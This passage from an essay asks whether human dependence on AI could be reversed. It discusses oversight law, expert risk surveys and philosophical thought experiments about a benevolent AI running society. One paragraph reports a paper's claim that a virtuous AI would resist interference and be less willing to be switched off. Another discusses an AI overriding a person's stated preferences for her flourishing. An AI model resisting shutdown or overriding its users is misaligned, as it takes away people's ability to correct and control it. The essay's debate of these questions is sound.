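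Even in full force, Article 14 would protect only part of what people need to return to working without AI. A bank could have a well-trained overseer and a working stop button but nobody left to assess loans by hand. If the overseer stopped the AI, customers would get no decisions, so she might leave a faulty system running.

EU financial rules come closer to addressing this problem. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to have exit strategies for technology suppliers that support their critical functions, which means planning how to move to another supplier or bring the work back in-house. However, a bank could satisfy this requirement by planning to switch from one company's AI to another's, which would not restore any human ability to do the work. Regulators could also require banks to process a sample of loans without AI each year,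 much as pilots practise without the autopilot.

### What specialists expect

Specialists worried about losing control of decisions before chatbots became popular. In 2022, Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 experts whether, by 2035, designers would make automated systems that let people easily control most decisions made with technology. In results published in 2023, 56% said no. The experts were not a representative sample and answered before ChatGPT's release, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

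The 2025 survey of 272 specialists by Saeri and colleagues is more recent and more detailed. The five risks the specialists rated most severe over the next five years were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Neither overreliance nor loss of human agency was among them.

However, two of the five could make dependence harder to reverse. Competition discourages companies and countries from reducing their dependence alone, and centralised power could leave nobody able to make them do so. On average, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe from competition at 16.6%, and from centralised power at 18.0%, if governments and companies continued as they were. With practical and affordable safeguards, these figures fell to about 7% and 11%. The specialists seem to think governments could do a lot about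 competition, though they may have had different safeguards in mind.

Even with such safeguards, the specialists gave each of the 24 risks in the survey, including overreliance and loss of human agency, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. One specialist put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of agency at 10% without new safeguards and 5% with them, citing gradual disempowerment. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that people could not "just turn it off". A third wrote that overreliance would be "extremely difficult to reverse once institutionalized".

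These probabilities are easy to misread because a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe. That is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output, and countries have recovered from much larger losses. One specialist pointed out that the threshold would be reached if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's pay, even in a future that was going well overall. The scale also included possibly irreversible outcomes, such as "authoritarian lock-in", but the survey did not measure how much of the probability came from each kind of outcome.

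The specialists may also be more worried than most, because they study AI risks and many volunteered for the survey. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a subject often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. A 5% chance of catastrophe would still justify precautions, but the survey doesn't estimate how likely dependence on AI is to become irreversible.

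## Would losing agency be bad if life went well?

Irreversible dependence on AI would be most dangerous if the AI later failed or stopped serving people. But many critics would object to it even if neither happened. Their objection is easiest to judge in an imaginary case where everything else goes well.

Suppose an AI runs the economy, the courts and the government, and will always be reliable and benevolent. People are healthy, safe and content, and they know the AI is in charge. They still choose their friends and hobbies, but the AI prevents bad choices from having serious consequences. Marta would once have designed flood barriers for her town. Now the AI designs them, they never fail, and she spends her days gardening.

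Nobody knows how to build such an AI, or how to be sure that they had built one. The case is still useful because it removes the practical reasons for keeping people in charge. Marta will never need to take over in an emergency, catch a dangerous mistake or threaten to strike. If she has still lost something, what she lost must matter for its own sake.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) imagines a more extreme version, in which "happy slaves" also let the AI choose their dinner, their partners and their votes. It argues that their lives would lose any coherent subjective meaning. This is partly a prediction about how people would feel. If it is right, they would not stay content for long, and a benevolent AI would have a reason to give some decisions back. It is harder to say whether Marta has lost anything if she never feels the loss.

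### Nozick's two machines

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reprints his 1989 version, in which friendly aliens offer everyone a lifetime in the machine. Someone who plugs in will feel that they are writing a great poem or bringing about world peace, and will forget having plugged in. Nozick thought people would have good reason to refuse, partly because they want to do things, not just feel that they are doing them.

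Most people do refuse. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 84% preferred reality. Philosophers long treated this reaction as a decisive objection to hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. A hedonist would say that Marta has lost nothing, as long as she enjoys gardening at least as much as she would have enjoyed engineering.

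But the experience machine takes away much more than agency. The woman who plugs in is wrong about nearly everything, and the people she loves there may not exist. Marta knows the truth about her life and has real friends, so someone could refuse the machine and still be happy to live under the AI.

Nozick also described a "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. This is much closer to Marta's situation.

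| | She knows the truth about her life | The results are real | She produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experience machine | No | No | No |
| Result machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benevolent AI | Yes | Yes | No |

Nozick wrote that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us". Anyone who reacts that way to the result machine has a reason to think Marta has lost something. However, the best-known surveys were about the experience machine, so we can't use them to tell how many people would react that way to the result machine.

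### Do people just dislike change?

People might refuse to enter the machine because they prefer whatever life they already have, a tendency called status quo bias. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students whether they would leave if they learned that they had been in a machine all along.

De Brigard's most quoted result, that only 13% chose reality, comes from a group of 24 people who were told that in reality they were in prison. Three of them chose to leave the machine. In a version that said only that life outside would be unlike the life they knew, 59% chose to stay. This is better evidence of status quo bias, but people may also have stayed because leaving would mean losing every relationship they had, as the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out, and it isn't irrational to care about that.

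Weijers tried to reduce the bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half of his life in a machine and had enjoyed that half more. Of the people asked, 55% thought he should choose the machine for the rest of his life. That undermines the claim that nearly everyone values reality over pleasure, but it doesn't show that reality is worthless, since 45% chose a much less enjoyable life for him.

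An earlier version of Weijers's experiment tests views about agency more directly. Students were told that people in the machine "still made autonomous decisions", whereas in the later version they were told that it only felt that way. About 60% of 124 students chose the machine for the stranger when his decisions would be real, compared with 55% when they would not. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the students came from different years. But it would probably be larger if most of them cared deeply about making real decisions.

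People are also more willing to take a pill that makes them feel better than to enter a machine. In a study by Hindriks and Douven, 29% chose the machine and 53% chose the pill. Pills are more familiar, which may explain part of the difference, but someone who takes the pill also stays in the real world and keeps acting in it.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse the machine. Risk aversion would be an even bigger problem in a survey about the benevolent AI. About a third of the students who refused Weijers's machine seemed to ignore part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Many people asked about Marta would probably worry that the AI might turn on her, even if the question firmly ruled that out.

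We can also ask the reversed question about Marta's town. Suppose the AI has always run it, and the residents could switch the AI off and govern themselves. Few would want to if their own flood barriers would fail and 50 people would drown every decade, but many more might if the only harm would be some flooded cellars. A person who answers this way values agency for its own sake, but not enough to accept 50 deaths a decade for it.

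To remove the tradeoff, some philosophers compare two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine. When Rowland asked people which a stranger should choose, more than 90% picked the real one, but he didn't let them answer that the two were equally good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should pick the real life, because they lose no pleasure by doing so. Such comparisons can suggest that agency has some value, but they can't show how much.

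### What if she only needs to feel in control?

A hedonist can accept that people are miserable when they feel powerless, and conclude that the AI should make them feel powerful. *Modern life is full of buttons that do absolutely nothing* (Bentley, 2026) describes office thermostats that change little or nothing but greatly reduce complaints about the temperature. A benevolent AI could likewise give Marta's town a council whose votes change nothing, and never tell anyone.

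Bentley supports the idea with a 1976 experiment that gave nursing-home residents more control over small matters, such as choosing a plant to look after or deciding when to watch a film. They felt better and lived longer. But the residents' choices were real, so the experiment didn't test whether an illusion of control would work as well. The difference in survival could also be due to chance. After 18 months, seven of the 47 residents with more control had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others.

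Desire theories of well-being explain why a sham council seems wrong. On these theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they actually get what they want. Most people who vote want their votes to count, so a sham council would make them worse off even if they never found out. Desire theories also imply that losing agency harms some people and not others. Marta loses something if she still wants to protect her town, but a neighbour who always hated responsibility may lose nothing.

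### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that having power over people can wrong them even when nobody uses it against them. In *Just Freedom* (2014) he discusses Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband, Torvald, adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes. But the law lets him forbid whatever he chooses, so she can do as she likes only while he allows it. Pettit calls the freedom she lacks non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power.

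Marta's position looks similar. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) concludes that if people shared the world with virtuous and extremely capable AI systems, whether people kept flourishing "would not be entirely up to us". It also finds that making an AI virtuous conflicts with making it safe, because on its account a virtuous agent has enough self-respect to resist arbitrary interference. A more virtuous AI might therefore be less willing to let people switch it off.

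Marta's position differs from Nora's in two important ways. Torvald could change his mind, so Nora has to keep him happy, which is part of what is wrong with her position. The AI in the test case will never change, so Marta doesn't have to flatter it. Nora is also her husband's inferior in a society where men are free, whereas everyone in Marta's town is equally subject to the AI. If domination is bad because it makes people anxious and servile, or ranks some above others, Marta may escape most of the harm. A follower of Pettit can reply that her freedom still depends on a will she can't check. The reply works only if the AI has a will and this kind of freedom matters even when it makes no difference to her life.

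People sometimes live well under authority they accept. A Benedictine monk vows to obey his abbot, who may decide what work he does and when he travels, and many monks find this life fulfilling. So a good life doesn't require control over most of one's circumstances. But the monk chose his vow as an adult, monks elect their abbot, and a monk who loses his faith can leave. Marta's grandchildren would be born under the AI and could never leave.

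### Achievement without need

Marta might care less about who has power than about having something worthwhile to do. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that achievement is a large part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation can produce good results that no person achieved. Marta's town has better flood barriers than ever, but she can't take pride in them. Even if the AI let her press the button that starts construction, the success would not be hers, because it would not depend on her skill or effort.

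In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how people could live in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. This would make more than jobs unnecessary. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or go shopping if an AI knew their tastes better than they did. Bostrom thinks people could still have purposes, because some goals include doing the thing oneself. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with her own strokes, so a robot can't do it for her. Likewise, a machine can't make the scarf if someone wants one knitted by a friend.

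Games and gifts could therefore replace much of what Marta has lost, but not all of it. She valued engineering because people would have drowned without it. She could enter a competition to design model barriers, but nobody's safety would depend on her entry.

Yet it would be strange to want people to be in danger just to have the chance to save them. A doctor may miss the satisfaction of treating a disease that a vaccine has wiped out, but her priorities would be badly wrong if she wished the vaccine had failed. The loss of achievement can be real, but it isn't a good reason to preserve the problems that made the achievement necessary. It is a better reason to leave people any important work that they can do as safely as an AI.

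### Susienka on dignity

Christine Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that something is lost when AI makes certain high-stakes decisions, even if it always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. These are decisions made by people who already have a duty to the person affected, such as a doctor's decision about a patient or a judge's about a defendant.

Suppose a judge sentences a man to life in prison. Susienka thinks the judge owes him what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect", the respect every person deserves simply as a person. To show it, the judge has to face what the sentence will do to the man's life and take responsibility for imposing it, which Susienka calls bearing the moral weight. She thinks an AI can't do this because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share human vulnerability. It also judges the man by statistics about people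 who resemble him, when he deserves to be judged as an individual.

The point about statistics is weaker than the rest. Doctors and judges also have to generalise from earlier cases, and a good AI could take more of the man's circumstances into account than a busy judge could. The argument about moral weight doesn't depend on the statistical point, because it would apply even to a perfectly accurate AI that couldn't understand what prison means to a person.

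Having a judge sign the AI's decision would not be enough, because she would only be reporting a result. She would have to consider the decision and endorse it as her own. Susienka doubts that many judges would overrule the system, and quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

Susienka also thinks that outsourcing decisions degrades the people who outsource them. She draws on John Dewey, who wrote in 1937 that democracies break down when citizens no longer feel "effective responsibility" for them. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself may start to ask whether the law is just. If an AI applies the law perfectly and no judge faces a defendant, people have fewer occasions to question it.

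The judge and her fellow citizens lose agency, while the defendant, who was never going to choose his own sentence, loses respect. Someone could reject the idea that making decisions is good in itself and still think the defendant deserves to hear his sentence from a person who understands it.

Requiring human judges out of respect for defendants can harm those defendants if an AI would judge more accurately. Suppose that among 1,000 innocent defendants, human judges would convict 20 and an AI would convict five. If every defendant had to have a human judge, 15 more innocent people would go to prison so that all 1,000 could receive proper recognition. Most of the defendants would probably choose the AI. Susienka allows for this by defending a right to a human decision rather than a ban on AI judges, and she accepts that people who have experienced biased treatment might prefer a machine.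 She thinks the public should decide which decisions the right covers, and is worried by a 2021 poll that found over half of Europeans in favour of replacing some legislators with AI.

### Four hard cases

So far, the test case has combined several possible losses. Other cases help to separate them.

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed. He has almost no control while he is tied up, but he planned this himself. In a similar example from Pettit, someone gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. If she asks for it at midnight and he refuses, he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms. Marta would likewise lose no autonomy by asking an AI to lock her savings away until she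 retires.

Suppose Marta's town lets an AI run its flood defences but votes every year on whether to continue. Marta still doesn't design the barriers, so she has lost that achievement. But the residents have no master, as long as they can judge the AI's work and have some other way to protect the town.

If the town makes the same arrangement permanent, the barriers are just as good and Marta's daily life doesn't change, but nobody can check the AI's power any more. Mill would object even if this bound only the residents who voted for it, because he thought that freedom could not include the right to give it up for good. Ulysses, by contrast, gave up his freedom for an hour so that he could go on using it afterwards.

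The last case is a person whose wishes have shrunk to fit her options. The philosopher Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Suppose Marta once had ten ambitions and could achieve six of them. The AI closes off some paths, and over the years she comes to want only three things, all of which she gets. She now satisfies 100% of her wishes instead of 60%, although she achieves half as much.

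A simple desire theory implies that Marta's life has improved. Isaiah Berlin saw the same problem with defining freedom as the absence of frustration, since a prisoner could then become free by learning to love his cell. But everyone's wishes adapt to some extent. Few people today regret that they can't become knights, and nobody thinks this harms them. What matters is how Marta's wishes changed. The new wish is her own if she tried engineering and found that she preferred gardening, but not if the AI made her lose interest because simple wishes are easier to satisfy.

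| Case | Her ends are her own | She is free from unchecked power | She does the important work herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses at the mast | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Revocable delegation | Yes | Yes, if she can really take it back | No |
| Irrevocable delegation | Yes, at least at first | No | No |
| Shrunken wishes | No, if the AI shrank them | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

An AI could try to keep Marta's wishes from shrinking by pushing her towards a more ambitious life than she says she wants. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when it would be acceptable for an AI to resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. If the AI decides both when to resist and what counts as flourishing, Marta will have larger ambitions, but they may be no more her own than the small ones were. It would be safer for the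 AI to leave options open and tell her about them.

### Klein's button

In a New York Times column on 18 October 2026, Ezra Klein asked readers, "Would You Press This Button?" Pressing it would bring them great wealth, new cures, cheap energy and freedom from drudgery. In exchange, China would advance so far beyond them that they would barely understand the world they lived in, and they could never take back control. Klein uses China as a stand-in for AI.

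In *Would I Press the AI Button?*, Fondacaro (2026) describes Klein's answer as "a troubled maybe-not". Klein draws on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama's view that people want recognition and struggle as well as prosperity, and says AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity". His most vivid example is his father, a mathematician. OpenAI's systems solved the central problems of his father's field in an afternoon.

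Fondacaro, who has worked in law and psychology, replies that most people already live in a world that others understand better. He doesn't know how his medicines were made or how the electrical grid keeps running. Many of his students grew up in places where distant institutions made the important decisions and rarely asked their opinion. For them, he writes, lacking comprehension and control is ordinary. He thinks people's sense of autonomy depends much more on having a real say at work, in health care and in public institutions than on whether anyone understands the latest mathematics.

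This is a good reply to the claim that people can't live well without understanding their world. It also shows that Klein's father has lost something most people never had. But Klein anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that he can't follow his father's mathematics and answers that, until now, some human could.

Fondacaro responds that control doesn't depend on individual understanding. Society controls MRI scanners through regulation, licensing and liability, even though most patients know nothing about the physics. That is true, but the regulator employs people who understand the physics. Fondacaro's stronger point is that experts can learn from AI. He cites a study of more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players over 71 years, which found that players made significantly better decisions after AI surpassed them and also tried moves that nobody had played before.

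The study shows that people can keep improving at something a machine does better, as Bostrom would expect. But the best Go programs still beat every one of those players, so the inferiority that troubles Klein remains. The study also provides little evidence about control, since a Go program has no power over the players.

Klein's button combines three losses. Inferiority need not be terrible, since people can enjoy a sport without being champions. Losing comprehension is worse, because it makes control harder. The permanent loss of control is the most serious, and Fondacaro's reply doesn't make it acceptable. He rejects a manufactured feeling of autonomy without real influence, and the institutions he relies on work only while people can still change them. A person could agree with him about everything else and still refuse to press the button.

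### Which concerns need agency to be good in itself?

Many concerns about AI disappear in Marta's world because they are about bad results. Others remain, but not all of them depend on the value of agency.

| Concern | Does it remain if the AI is always reliable and kind? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can take over when the AI fails | No | Results |
| People follow the AI's mistakes | No | Results |
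| People lose their bargaining power and then their living standards | No | Results |
| The AI changes what people want without their knowledge | Yes, if a kind AI would do this | Autonomy |
| People live under a power they cannot check | Yes | Non-domination |
| A defendant or patient never faces a person who takes responsibility | Yes | Respect |
| People have no important achievements of their own | Yes | Agency as good in itself |
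| Citizens no longer take responsibility for their society | Yes | Agency as good in itself |

If machines choose better than people, Vallor's regret about lost practical wisdom also depends on agency being good in itself. The part of Mill's argument that applies even to perfect advice depends on this too, unless practice in choosing also makes people happier.

The thought experiments give some reason to believe that agency is good in itself, since many people reject a life that someone else lives for them, and status quo bias doesn't fully explain their reluctance. But the experiments give no reason to think that agency matters more than preventing large numbers of deaths. The loss of agency is therefore a much stronger objection to an AI that writes people's wedding speeches than to one that prevents floods.

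Someone who cares only about results can still refuse a permanent handover, because nobody could be sure that a real AI was like Marta's. Suppose a permanent handover would make life 20% better if the AI stayed kind, but destroy everything of value if it didn't. A handover that people could reverse would make life only 15% better, and they would lose 10% if they had to stop it. If *q* is the chance that the AI turns out badly, the expected gains are:

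permanent handover: 0.20(1 − *q*) − *q*

reversible handover: 0.15(1 − *q*) − 0.10*q*

The reversible handover is better whenever *q* is above about 5%. When *q* is 10%, its expected gain is 12.5%, compared with 8% for the permanent handover.
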